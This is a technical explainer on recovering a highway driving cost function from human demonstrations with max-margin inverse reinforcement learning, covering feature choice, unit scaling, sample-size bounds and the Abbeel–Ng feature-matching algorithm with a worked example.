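# Recovering a driving cost function from human demonstrations with max-margin inverse reinforcement learning

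## What is to be recovered, and from what

In a self-driving car, the motion planner is the software that decides where the car will be over the next few seconds. A common design uses a cost function to give each of many possible paths a number for how bad it is, called its cost, and picks the path with the lowest cost. Max-margin inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning the cost function from recordings of people driving. These methods look for a cost function that gives the recorded driving a lower cost than the alternatives, by a clear margin.

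The obvious alternative is to write the cost by hand, but it is hard to decide how much weight each term should get. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) lists what a highway driver trades off: a safe following distance, distance from the kerb, distance from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, not too many lane changes, "and so on". The cost must also set the terms of each tradeoff, such as how many seconds stuck behind a lorry are worth one lane change, or how much closer to the kerb the car should go to gain a metre from a cyclist. Abbeel and Ng wrote that, although they could both drive competently, they did not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for "driving well". They granted that the goal may be easy to state in English, suggesting "personal happiness", but a planner cannot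 compute happiness from positions and speeds. Engineers therefore adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right, and a change that improves merging may worsen behaviour at roundabouts. Based on their own work on robots and conversations with engineers in industry, Abbeel and Ng considered this a significant barrier to using such planners.

### States, features and weights

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, completely enough that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of what comes next. What it must include depends on the task. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) suggest that position, orientation and velocity may be enough for a car navigating a city; a racing car's state would also need to describe the engine, tyres and suspension. For a driving cost to penalise closeness to other cars, the state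 must also include the surrounding traffic.

An *action* is what the driver does in a state. Abbeel and Ng's highway simulator had only five actions: steering to one of three lanes, or driving off the road on the left or the right. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states over time. A *demonstration* is a recorded stretch of human driving used as training data, and the person who drove it is called the *expert*, regardless of skill.

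A *feature* is a measured property of a state, such as whether the car is in the right lane or how close the nearest car is. Stack the features into a list of numbers $f(s)$, give each one a *weight*, and the linear cost of a state is

$$c(s) = w \cdot f(s) = w_1 f_1(s) + w_2 f_2(s) + \dots + w_k f_k(s).$$

Suppose one feature equals 1 when the car is tailgating and another equals 1 when it is outside the right lane, with weights of 10 and 1. Tailgating then has a cost of 11 in the middle lane and 10 in the right lane, while driving in the middle lane without tailgating has a cost of 1. The designer chooses the features, and the weights must be recovered from the demonstrations.

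Planners usually minimise cost, while reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise reward. Here, reward is minus cost, so the weights only change sign. Tailgating has weight 10 in the cost and −10 in the reward, and minimising the cost gives the same driving as maximising the reward. For the rest of this section, $w$ stands for the reward weights, as in Abbeel and Ng, and the reward of a state is $R(s) = w \cdot f(s)$.

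Driving takes time, so the rewards along a trajectory have to add up to something. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, shrinks later rewards: the reward at step $t$ counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, a collision ten seconds ahead counts for about 37 per cent of a collision now. The *value* of a policy $\pi$ is the discounted total reward that it collects on average, over the chance in where it starts and in what the traffic does. Three lines turn this into something much simpler:

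$$V(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

$$= E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, w \cdot f(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

$$= w \cdot E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t f(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

The first line defines value, the second substitutes the linear reward, and the third moves $w$ outside the sum and the average, which is allowed because the weights are the same at every step and on every trajectory. The remaining factor, $\mu(\pi)$, is the list of *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature under the policy. If a policy always produced the same three-step trajectory, tailgating only at the second and third steps, its tailgating entry with $\gamma = 0.9$ would be $0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$. With a reward weight of −10, that entry would contribute −17.1 to the value.

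Nearly everything in the max-margin methods rests on this identity. However complicated a policy is, its value depends on it only through $k$ numbers, its feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations are therefore equally good under every possible set of weights. The requirement that the expert have a higher value than some alternative policy becomes $w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu) > 0$, where $\mu_E$ and $\mu$ are the feature expectations of the expert and the alternative. This is a single linear inequality in the unknown weights, and computers can easily solve large sets of such inequalities.

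A limitation of the identity is that $\mu$ omits anything the features don't measure. If no feature records the indicator, a driver who always signals and one who never does can have the same $\mu$.

### Inferring the cost instead of copying the actions

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and produces behaviour. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines inverse reinforcement learning as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or its observed behaviour. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea, which predates the name, to work on "inverse optimal control" in 1964.

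The main alternative to inverse reinforcement learning is *behavioural cloning*, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's actions directly from states or sensor data, without a cost function. For example, the expert might be a driver in the right lane who comes up behind a slow lorry while a faster car approaches in the middle lane. She eases off, lets the faster car go by, pulls out, passes the lorry and returns to the right.

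Behavioural cloning pairs each situation in this scene with her action. When the lorry is near, she eases off if the middle lane is occupied and steers left if it is clear. With enough such pairs, a learning algorithm fits a function from situations to actions. Inverse reinforcement learning compares what she did with what she could have done instead. She waited rather than cut in ahead of the faster car, which suggests that closeness to that car weighs more with her than a few seconds' delay. She passed the lorry rather than sit behind it for the next twenty kilometres, which suggests that a long delay weighs more than two lane changes. The output is a set of weights that makes her choice the best one available.

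If roadworks close the middle lane and no recording contained a closed lane, the cloned function has to extrapolate, and it may well steer left because the lorry is near and no car is alongside. A planner with the fitted cost computes a new plan for the scene. If the cost includes a feature for leaving the open road, and the weight on that feature is large enough, the lowest-cost plan is to stay behind the lorry. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) describe the difference as one between asking how an expert solves a task and asking why the expert acts that way, and they expect the second question to be useful when conditions change. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose footstep planner used a cost recovered from demonstrations, which let the planning strategy carry over to different terrain.

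Cloning produced one of the field's oldest successes, ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon project of the late 1980s that Osa and colleagues recount. Its neural network took in a 30-by-32-unit camera image, passed it through five hidden units and chose among 30 outputs, and it drove a vehicle across North America. Cloning also needs no planner and no model of how traffic responds to the car, whereas Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner knows everything about the environment except the reward and can solve the planning problem again each time the weights change.

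The main advantage of inverse reinforcement learning over copying the expert's actions is that it needs less data. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 blocks, a few of which carried a reward. The learner saw an expert's trajectories, and 30 per cent of attempted moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. One copying rule repeated the expert's action in any state it had seen before and moved at random elsewhere; two others copied the expert's most frequent action, or its mix of actions, within each block. Inverse reinforcement learning came close to the expert's performance after only a few trajectories, far fewer than the copying rules needed. The test favoured it, though, because the true reward was a weighted sum of the features the learner had, the expert was optimal, and the block-based rules could never have matched the expert, since one rule per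 block cannot express an optimal route. A modern neural network would be a stronger baseline. The result still supports the basic intuition that a few weights take less data to determine than an action for every state.

### The zero reward

Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor of an environment are known, but the reward is not. The problem is to find a reward for which some observed behaviour, assumed to be optimal, is in fact optimal. They first treated the case where the whole policy is known, with a separate reward for each state and then with a linear reward. They then treated the more realistic case where the learner has only a finite set of trajectories. Driving is an example of the latter case, because no recording shows what the driver would have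 done in every possible state.

For a finite set of states and a fully known policy, they worked out exactly which rewards qualify. Label the actions so that $a_1$ is the observed one in each state, let $P_a$ be the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, and let $R$ list the reward of every state. The observed policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0,$$

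where the symbol at the end means that every entry is at least zero. This is less forbidding than it looks. The part $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is just the value of each state for someone who keeps to the observed policy. So the condition requires that, in every state, the observed action leads on average to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would.

The condition holds for $R = 0$, because every value is then zero and so is every difference. Under this reward, the careful overtaking and a crash into the back of the lorry score the same, so both are optimal, and so is anything else the driver might have done. A method that only looked for a reward consistent with the recording could return the zero reward and be formally correct. Ng and Russell used the term degeneracy for the general problem that a large set of rewards, of which the zero reward is the most trivial,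 makes the same observed behaviour optimal. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) repeats the warning, including the all-zero example, when it sets up the problem.

The margin was introduced as a way to choose among these candidates. Ng and Russell suggested preferring the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. In practice, as The Gradient's explainer *Learning from humans* describes, they maximised the gap in quality between the observed action and the next best one. They also limited the size of the rewards, since otherwise multiplying them all by ten would widen the gap tenfold without changing which actions are best, and added a penalty on size that favours simple rewards with few non-zero entries. The result is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse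 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to whole policies, requiring the expert's total reward to exceed that of any alternative by a margin. The zero reward has no gap, so it is ruled out whenever another candidate has one. Feature matching and maximum margin planning, the two fitting methods that this reference covers, both build on this idea.

But a preference for wide cost gaps is not evidence about the driver. Ng and Russell themselves called their criteria "natural heuristics". A driver may have been nearly indifferent between passing the lorry and staying behind it, yet a rule that maximizes the gap will tend to return weights under which she strongly preferred one to the other.

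### A policy, a cost for new roads, an account of values

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* quotes two reasons Ng and Russell gave for wanting the reward, which were to model how humans and animals learn and to build an agent that behaves successfully in a particular domain. For driving, it helps to split the second reason into success on the roads where the recordings were made and success elsewhere, because an agent can succeed on those roads and fail on others. Evidence that a fitted cost serves one of these three purposes is not automatically evidence that it serves the others.

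The most modest goal is a policy that drives like the human, and this is all that Abbeel and Ng promise. They say that their method may never recover the expert's reward, but that the policy will still perform close to the expert under that unknown reward. Both can be true because, by the identity above, policies with the same feature expectations have the same value whatever the weights are. The guarantee applies to bad driving as well as good. One of the styles they demonstrated in their simulator was to hit as many cars as possible, and the learned policy imitated it.

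A more ambitious goal is to recover a cost that yields good driving in new places. Suppose one cost penalizes any gap under fifty metres, and another penalizes any gap shorter than the car's braking distance. On a dry road at one steady speed, the two may be the same, and no one could tell them apart from recordings made there. On ice, they differ because the braking distance is several times longer. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) makes the general point that rewards explaining the same behaviour equally well may lead to different policies in a new setting. Hand-written rewards fail in a similar way. In the example from *Inverse Reward Design*, a designer has clean roads in mind and ends up with a car that drives too fast on snow. Demonstrations from dry roads also lack information about slippery ones,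 though nobody chose to omit it.

Another possible target is a true account of what the driver values. A driver who stays in the right lane may like it there. He may also have an exit coming up, be doing what his instructor taught him, or have failed to notice that the middle lane was free. A positive weight on the right lane fits all of these explanations, but it reflects what he likes only in the first. Even a true account can be the wrong thing to put in a car, if the driver values arriving early at other people's risk. A planner might also drive very well on weights that describe no real driver.

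An engineer who only wants a working planner doesn't need the recovered cost function to describe what the driver values, but AI alignment researchers often do. Some of them have proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a way for AI systems to learn what people want from their behavior, which is called value learning. Driving is a small, convenient test case because the list of plausible features is fairly short, demonstrations are easy to record, and researchers can ask the driver afterwards what mattered to them.

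## Choosing the features and measuring the demonstrations

A fitting method only sets the weights on the features, so much of the result depends on what the engineer decides beforehand. She chooses the features and their units, how many seconds of driving to count, and whose driving to record.

### A feature list for a highway

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) uses a typical list of features. Its data come from NGSIM, which records the position of every vehicle on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101 ten times a second. The paper fits the weights with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a probabilistic alternative to the max-margin methods, but the preparation is the same for both.

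The cost function uses eight features. Speed measures progress. Three features measure discomfort: acceleration along the road, acceleration across it, and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. The risk from the car ahead is $e^{-h}$, where $h$ is the headway, the number of seconds the driver would need to reach that car's present position. A matching feature measures the risk from the car behind. Another feature equals 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise, and the last adds up the braking that the driver's manoeuvre is predicted to force on other vehicles.

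Each formula builds in an assumption about driving. With $e^{-h}$, reducing the headway from two seconds to one adds 0.23 to the risk, while reducing it from four seconds to three adds only 0.03. The weight scales this curve without changing its shape, so no weight on this feature can reproduce the preference of a driver who is relaxed at any headway above 1.5 seconds and alarmed below it. Choi and Kim note in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is often hard to specify by hand a set of features whose weighted sum gives the true reward.

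Huang and colleagues fixed the collision weight at −10 instead of learning it, because the model then matched the recorded driving better. Ordinary traffic recordings contain few or no collisions, so they show that drivers avoid crashing but hardly show how much a driver would give up to avoid it. The chosen weight therefore doesn't measure any driver's aversion to crashing. An engineer can also leave collisions out of the cost. In the standard formulation in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025), the planner minimises its cost only over collision-free positions, so it needs no collision weight.

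### Units change the answer

A max-margin method chooses the weights with the smallest norm, $\sqrt{w_1^2 + \dots + w_k^2}$, that make the demonstration beat the alternatives by a fixed margin. Which weights it chooses depends on the units of the features.

Suppose a driver brakes early and gently behind a queue, and the only alternative in the data is to brake late. Braking late brings the car 10 metres further inside a safe gap and adds 2 units of jerk. With cost weights and a margin of 1, the requirement is

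$$10\,w_{\text{gap}} + 2\,w_{\text{jerk}} \ge 1.$$

The smallest weights that satisfy $10\,w_{\text{gap}} + 2\,w_{\text{jerk}} \ge 1$ are proportional to their coefficients, which gives $w_{\text{gap}} = 10/104 \approx 0.096$ and $w_{\text{jerk}} = 2/104 \approx 0.019$. If we measure the gap in car lengths of 5 metres instead, the requirement becomes $2\,w_{\text{gap}} + 2\,w_{\text{jerk}} \ge 1$, and the smallest weights are both 0.25. The gap weight is then 0.05 per metre, compared with 0.096 before.

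In the first fit, a metre of lost gap adds five times as much to the cost as a unit of jerk, and in the second it adds a fifth as much. If a planner can keep one more metre of gap by accepting one more unit of jerk, it will brake harder with the first set of weights and give up the metre with the second, although both were fitted to the same driving. Changing the unit by a factor of 5 changed the tradeoff by a factor of 25 because the unit affects both the margin requirement and the conversion of the weights. Further recordings would help if they showed the driver trading gap against jerk directly, because the ratio would then depend more on the data and less on the preference for small weights.

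Units also affect the guarantee that matching the expert's feature expectations is enough. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, give a counterexample with two features that have equal true weights. The learned policy matches the expert on the second feature and falls short by a small amount $\varepsilon$ on the first. If the features are then multiplied by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the learned policy's value as a share of the expert's is

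$$1 - \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{E,2}},$$

where $\mu_{E,2}$ is the expert's total for the second feature. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\mu_{E,2} = 1$, the share is 0.9 when the scales agree. If the first feature really counts a hundred times as much as the chosen units imply, the share is −9. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Abbeel and Ng, who assume features between 0 and 1 and true weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. But it shows how much that assumption matters in driving, where a collision may count thousands of times as much as a moment in the wrong lane.

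Neu and Szepesvári also ran the max-margin method on a 10-by-10 grid with five features and ten expert trajectories of 100 steps. They measured the squared difference between the learned policy and the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visited. The mean error was 0.047 with the original features and 0.070 when they mixed the features using a random matrix, which kept the true reward a weighted sum of the features. The error of their own gradient method stayed close to zero in both cases. The increase for the max-margin method is small compared with the spread of its errors with the original features (0.148). The measure also suits the gradient method, which directly minimises the difference from the expert's actions, whereas Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method is designed only to match the expert's value.

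Huang and colleagues divided each trajectory's feature totals by the largest value of that feature in the dataset, so that each ran from 0 to 1. The result is then the same whether distance is measured in metres or car lengths. But the scale depends on the most extreme event in the recordings, so one emergency stop can shrink everyone else's braking values to a few hundredths. Any scale is a guess that one unit of each feature matters about equally. The engineer may as well make that guess deliberately, then refit with other reasonable scales and check whether the planner's choices change.

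### How long to count, and whose driving

Huang and colleagues counted features over five seconds, which is long enough to capture a lane change but not always the reason for it. A driver who pulls out to pass a lorry incurs the penalty for the lane change at once but saves most of the time later. If the fit counts only the first five seconds, the small time saving in that window has to outweigh the whole lane-change penalty, so the weight on delay comes out too high. A planner that also looks five seconds ahead may need that inflated weight to overtake at all, but the weight overstates how much the driver minds waiting.

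Recordings also need cleaning, and jerk suffers most because it is computed by differencing positions three times. At ten readings a second, position errors of 5 centimetres can produce apparent jerks of hundreds of metres per second cubed, while ordinary driving produces only a few. Huang and colleagues first smoothed the positions over two-second windows. The human trajectories were still too rough to compare with the smooth curves that served as alternatives, so the researchers replaced each one with a smooth curve that had the same start and end conditions, which means the jerk feature describes the fitted curve more than how the driver accelerated and braked.

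Fischer, Werling and colleagues note in *Test-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Scenario-Based Testing* that the approach requires high-quality expert demonstrations, which are expensive. Traffic recordings are cheaper, but they include whoever was on the road. Pooling them can also produce an average that matches no individual driver. If half the drivers keep a one-second headway and half keep three seconds, the average is two seconds, which none of them keeps.

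Huang and colleagues compared one set of weights for all drivers with a separate set for each, and the separate sets predicted the recorded driving significantly better. The test probably favored the separate sets. Each vehicle was on the recorded stretch for about 50 to 70 seconds, and the researchers took 50 five-second clips from that time, 35 for training and 15 for testing. Clips that add up to 250 seconds must overlap, and with a random split nearly every test clip overlaps training clips from the same driver. The comparison is still good evidence that drivers differ, but weaker evidence that one driver's weights will predict that person's driving on another day.

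### What an omitted feature does

Abbeel and Ng allow for a reward that the features don't fully capture. Write the true reward as

$$R^*(s) = w^* \cdot f(s) + e(s),$$

where $e(s)$ is whatever the features miss in state $s$. They state that the learned policy will then be worse than the expert by no more than $O(\lVert e\rVert_\infty)$, meaning a constant times the largest error in any state. They call this a graceful degradation.

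The missing part can change the value of any policy by at most $\lVert e\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. It can raise the expert's value and lower the learned policy's, so the extra shortfall can reach $2\lVert e\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, which is 200 times the largest error when $\gamma = 0.99$.

A driver might slow down at a junction hidden behind a hedge even though the road ahead looks empty, and no feature records how far she can see. If her true reward loses 0.5 at every step spent passing the junction at full speed, and the features capture everything else exactly, the largest error is 0.5 and the bound is 100. Since rewards lie between −1 and 1, that equals the difference between receiving zero reward and receiving the maximum at every step. The actual shortfall would be much smaller, because the car passes the junction in a few seconds, but the bound is the same for a car that is slightly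 timid everywhere and for one that passes the hedge at full speed.

The fitted cost still has to account for the driver slowing down, but it can do so in the wrong place. If she drives at 60 km/h and drops to 30 km/h for a tenth of the time, her average speed is 57 km/h. A policy that holds a steady 57 km/h matches that average without ever slowing at a junction. Recording more of her driving makes the estimate of her average speed more precise but doesn't reveal the hedge. Plotting where her driving scores badly under the fitted cost might reveal it, because the bad scores would cluster at junctions. The engineer would still need a map or sensor log that contains the hedge to add it as a feature.

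Neu and Szepesvári tested a milder version of this problem on their grid by adding random noise to every feature, up to half of that feature's maximum, so that the true reward was no longer a weighted sum of the features given to the learner. The max-margin method's mean error rose from 0.047 to 0.247. The error of their gradient method, with its best-performing update rule, rose from 0.005 to 0.016, so the harm from a bad feature list depends partly on the fitting method.

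### Lawful and outlaw driving

Including every feature anyone can think of protects against omissions, but a long list can increase the number of demonstrations needed. Abbeel and Ng point out that a weighted sum can represent any reward if every combination of state and action has its own feature. In their grid experiment, though, the learner needed fewer demonstrations when they specified in advance which of the 64 features carried a reward.

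Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem on a simulated highway with two experts and many irrelevant features. The "lawful" expert drives fast but not in the right lane, and the "outlaw" drives fast except near police cars. Both rules depend on a combination of circumstances, which a weighted sum of separate features can't express. If driving fast adds 2 to the reward and being near a police car subtracts 3, driving fast still scores 2 more than driving slowly, whether or not a police car is near. Their method, FIRL, builds new features by joining existing ones with "and", such as "fast and near a police car", and keeps those that help explain the expert's behavior.

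They compared FIRL with Abbeel and Ng's method and with maximum margin planning (MMP), which requires a wider margin over worse alternatives. They also tried MMPBoost, which extends MMP by training small decision trees as new features. They tested a second version of MMPBoost that started with one feature they knew was relevant, an indicator for the lowest speed.

| Policy | Lawful: mispredicted | Lawful: feature distance | Lawful: average speed | Outlaw: mispredicted | Outlaw: feature distance | Outlaw: average speed |
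|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 | 0% | 0 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost, started from speed | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

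Feature distance is the gap between the policy's feature expectations and the expert's. Both max-margin methods failed. Their policies drove at close to the lowest speed, 1, while the experts averaged about 2.4. Abbeel and Ng's method did only slightly better than the random policy.

Levine and colleagues blame the irrelevant features, which swamped the few that mattered. The MMPBoost results support this explanation, because MMPBoost's decision trees can express combinations of features and it still did no better than plain MMP. The lack of combinations therefore can't be the whole explanation.

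The version that started from the speed feature shows that summary numbers can miss bad driving. On the lawful task, it matched the expert's average speed to three decimal places and mispredicted only slightly more often than FIRL. But when Levine and colleagues watched the policies drive, the lawful policy sometimes sped in the right lane, which the lawful expert avoided, and the outlaw policy frequently sped past police cars, which the outlaw expert avoided.

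FIRL's creators ran this comparison on a highway task with many irrelevant features, which FIRL was designed to ignore, so the size of its lead doesn't carry over to a problem with ten well-chosen features. FIRL still mispredicted the expert more than a fifth of the time. A year later, *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popovic and Koltun, 2011) replaced the weighted sum with a non-linear reward, learned together with the relevance of each feature.

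### How many recordings are enough

Once the features are fixed, measuring the expert is a matter of averaging. For each of $m$ recorded trajectories, add up the discounted features, then take the mean:

$$\hat\mu_E = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t f\big(s_t^{(i)}\big).$$

If one trajectory has a tailgating total of 1.71 and another has none, the estimate is their average, 0.855. Recordings are finite, so the engineer cuts each one off after $H$ steps. Abbeel and Ng show that $H = \log_\gamma(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ keeps the error from this cutoff to at most $\varepsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, keeping the error to at most 1 takes about 458 steps, or 46 seconds. A five-second clip could reach only about 40 per cent of the largest possible total.

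They also prove how many trajectories are sufficient. For the learned policy to come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's value with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the true weights are, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average of independent measurements, each within a known range, is far from its expected value. Multiplying the totals by $1-\gamma$ puts them between 0 and 1. The chance that one feature's average is then wrong by more than $\tau$ is at most $2e^{-2\tau^2 m}$, and the chance that any of the $k$ averages is wrong by that much is at most $2k\,e^{-2\tau^2 m}$. If none is, setting $\tau = \varepsilon(1-\gamma)/(2\sqrt{k})$ keeps the whole list within $\varepsilon/2$ of the truth, which leaves the other $\varepsilon/2$ for the fitting. Requiring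 the chance of failure to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the formula.

With 15 features, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 10$ on totals that can reach 100, $\varepsilon(1-\gamma) = 0.1$, the fraction is $30/0.01 = 3{,}000$, and $\ln 600 \approx 6.4$. About 19,200 trajectories are therefore sufficient, which is roughly 245 hours of driving at 46 seconds each. For comparison, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2023) used more than 500 hours of expert driving to train the trajectory scorer in *DriveIRL*, for a car that drove in dense urban traffic. The theorem doesn't cover their method, but the amounts of data are of the same order of magnitude.

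An $\varepsilon$ of 10 is also a loose standard. Under the theorem's assumptions, a collision that lasts one step lowers the total by at most 1, so a policy that crashes on every journey could still be within 10 of the expert. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 1 multiplies the number of trajectories required by a hundred, to about 1.9 million.

In their 2004 highway experiment, however, Abbeel and Ng estimated 15 features from a single two-minute trajectory, and the learned policies visibly reproduced the demonstrated styles. This is possible because 19,200 trajectories are sufficient but not necessary. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the totals, so its bound must hold even for experts whose driving varies wildly from one trajectory to the next. If a driver always keeps to the middle lane, one recording is enough to measure her lane features exactly. More generally, the typical error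 of an average is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{m}$. The calculation above requires each average to be within about 1.3 per cent of its range. If the totals have a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the range, 15 trajectories reduce the typical error to that level, though without the theorem's 95 per cent guarantee for all the features at once.

Two minutes of simulated highway driving also include many separate encounters with other cars, so one long recording partly substitutes for several short ones. And the experiment's test was easier to pass than the theorem's. There was no known true reward against which to measure a shortfall, so Abbeel and Ng chose a policy by inspection and judged by eye whether it drove in the demonstrated style.

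## Fitting the weights by matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm finds the weights by alternating between two computations. The first finds weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far, and the second finds the best policy under those weights. The algorithm then adds the new policy to the list and recomputes the weights, repeating until no weights put the expert ahead of every policy on the list by more than a small amount. In this section, $w$ again stands for reward weights.

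### The loop

1. Pick any policy $\pi_0$ and compute its feature expectations $\mu_0$.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin $t$.
3. If $t \le \varepsilon$, stop.
4. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy under those weights.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Written out, step 2 is

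$$\max_{t,\,w}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\mu_E \ge w\cdot\mu_j + t \;\text{ for every policy } j \text{ on the list}, \qquad \lVert w\rVert_2 \le 1.$$

The limit on the length of $w$ serves the same purpose as Ng and Russell's limit on the size of the rewards. A standard quadratic programming solver can handle step 2, which isn't a linear program like theirs because the length involves squares. Fixing the margin at 1 and looking for the shortest weights, as in the earlier braking example, gives weights in the same direction as step 2 does.

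Abbeel and Ng point out that this is the problem a support vector machine solves. This classifier separates two groups of points with a flat boundary, placed so that the gap on either side is as wide as possible. If the expert's feature expectations are labeled $+1$ and those of the listed policies $-1$, then $w$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, so any support vector machine software can do step 2. Unusually, there is only one positive example, and the loop generates the negative ones as it goes.

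The convex hull of the listed policies' feature expectations is the set of all their weighted averages. The largest margin $t$ is the distance from the expert's feature expectations to the nearest point in this hull, and $w$ points from there towards the expert's. A feature's weight is therefore positive if the expert has more of that feature than the nearest point does, and negative if the expert has less.

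Step 4 makes progress because the best policy under $w$ scores at least as well as the expert under $w$, provided that some policy can produce the expert's feature expectations. Once this best policy is on the list, the expert no longer outscores every listed policy by the margin under $w$, so step 2 must change the direction of the weights.

### Why close feature expectations are enough

Suppose the feature expectations of a policy $\pi$ are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. Let $w^*$ be the expert's true weights, which nobody knows, and assume only that their absolute values add up to at most 1. Then

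$$|w^*\cdot\mu(\pi) - w^*\cdot\mu_E| = |w^*\cdot(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E)| \le \lVert w^*\rVert_2\,\lVert\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\rVert_2 \le 1\cdot\varepsilon.$$

The first inequality holds by Cauchy–Schwarz, because the dot product $x \cdot y$ of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The second holds because the square root of a sum of squares is at most the sum of the absolute values, so $\lVert w^*\rVert_2 \le 1$.

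The same $\varepsilon$ works for every admissible $w^*$. The weights that the loop found don't appear in the proof, since they only help to find the policy.

The bound is two-sided, so a policy that matches the expert can't be much better than the expert either. Syed and Schapire's variant in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* can improve on the expert when the engineer already knows the sign of each weight.

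### From a list of policies to one driver

When the loop stops, it returns the whole list of policies. For every admissible reward, at least one policy on the list has a value of at least the expert's minus $\varepsilon$. That policy can differ from one reward to another, so the guarantee isn't enough to choose one for the car.

Abbeel and Ng offer two ways out. The designer can examine the policies and pick one that drives acceptably, or a second quadratic program can find the shares $\lambda_j$ that bring a weighted average of the list as close as possible to the expert:

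$$\min_{\lambda}\; \Big\lVert \mu_E - \sum_j \lambda_j\,\mu_j \Big\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lambda_j \ge 0,\; \sum_j \lambda_j = 1.$$

At the start of each journey, the car then picks policy $j$ with probability $\lambda_j$ and follows it until the end. The feature expectations of this mixture are the weighted average, which lies within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, so the proof above applies. A mixture of at most $k+1$ policies (16 for 15 features) does equally well, however long the list is.

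### Three policies and one expert

Two features are enough to follow the loop by hand. Let them be the share of time in the right lane and the share of time at an unsafe gap. (Multiplying discounted totals by $1-\gamma$ turns them into shares.) The expert's feature expectations are $(0.7, 0.1)$, and the car has three policies to choose from:

- A never uses the right lane and never follows too closely: $(0, 0)$.
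- B stays in the right lane throughout and spends 40 per cent of the time at an unsafe gap: $(1, 0.4)$.
- C spends 60 per cent of the time in the right lane and always keeps a safe gap: $(0.6, 0)$.

The loop starts with only A on the list, so the weights point from A to the expert, in the direction $(0.7, 0.1)$. The distance between the two is $\sqrt{0.49+0.01} = 0.707$. These weights reward unsafe gaps because the expert has some and A has none. Under them, A scores 0, C scores 0.42 and B scores 0.74, so the loop adds B to the list.

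The average of A and B closest to the expert is now 64 per cent B, at $(0.638, 0.255)$, and the distance has fallen to 0.167. The expert spends slightly more time in the right lane than this average and much less at an unsafe gap, so the weights become $(0.37, -0.93)$. Under these weights, A and B both score 0 and C scores 0.22, so the loop adds C.

The expert lies exactly between B and C, since

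$$0.75\,(0.6,\,0) + 0.25\,(1,\,0.4) = (0.7,\,0.1).$$

The distance is zero, so the loop stops. A car that drives 75 per cent of its journeys as C and 25 per cent as B has the same value as the expert under every weighting of these two features.

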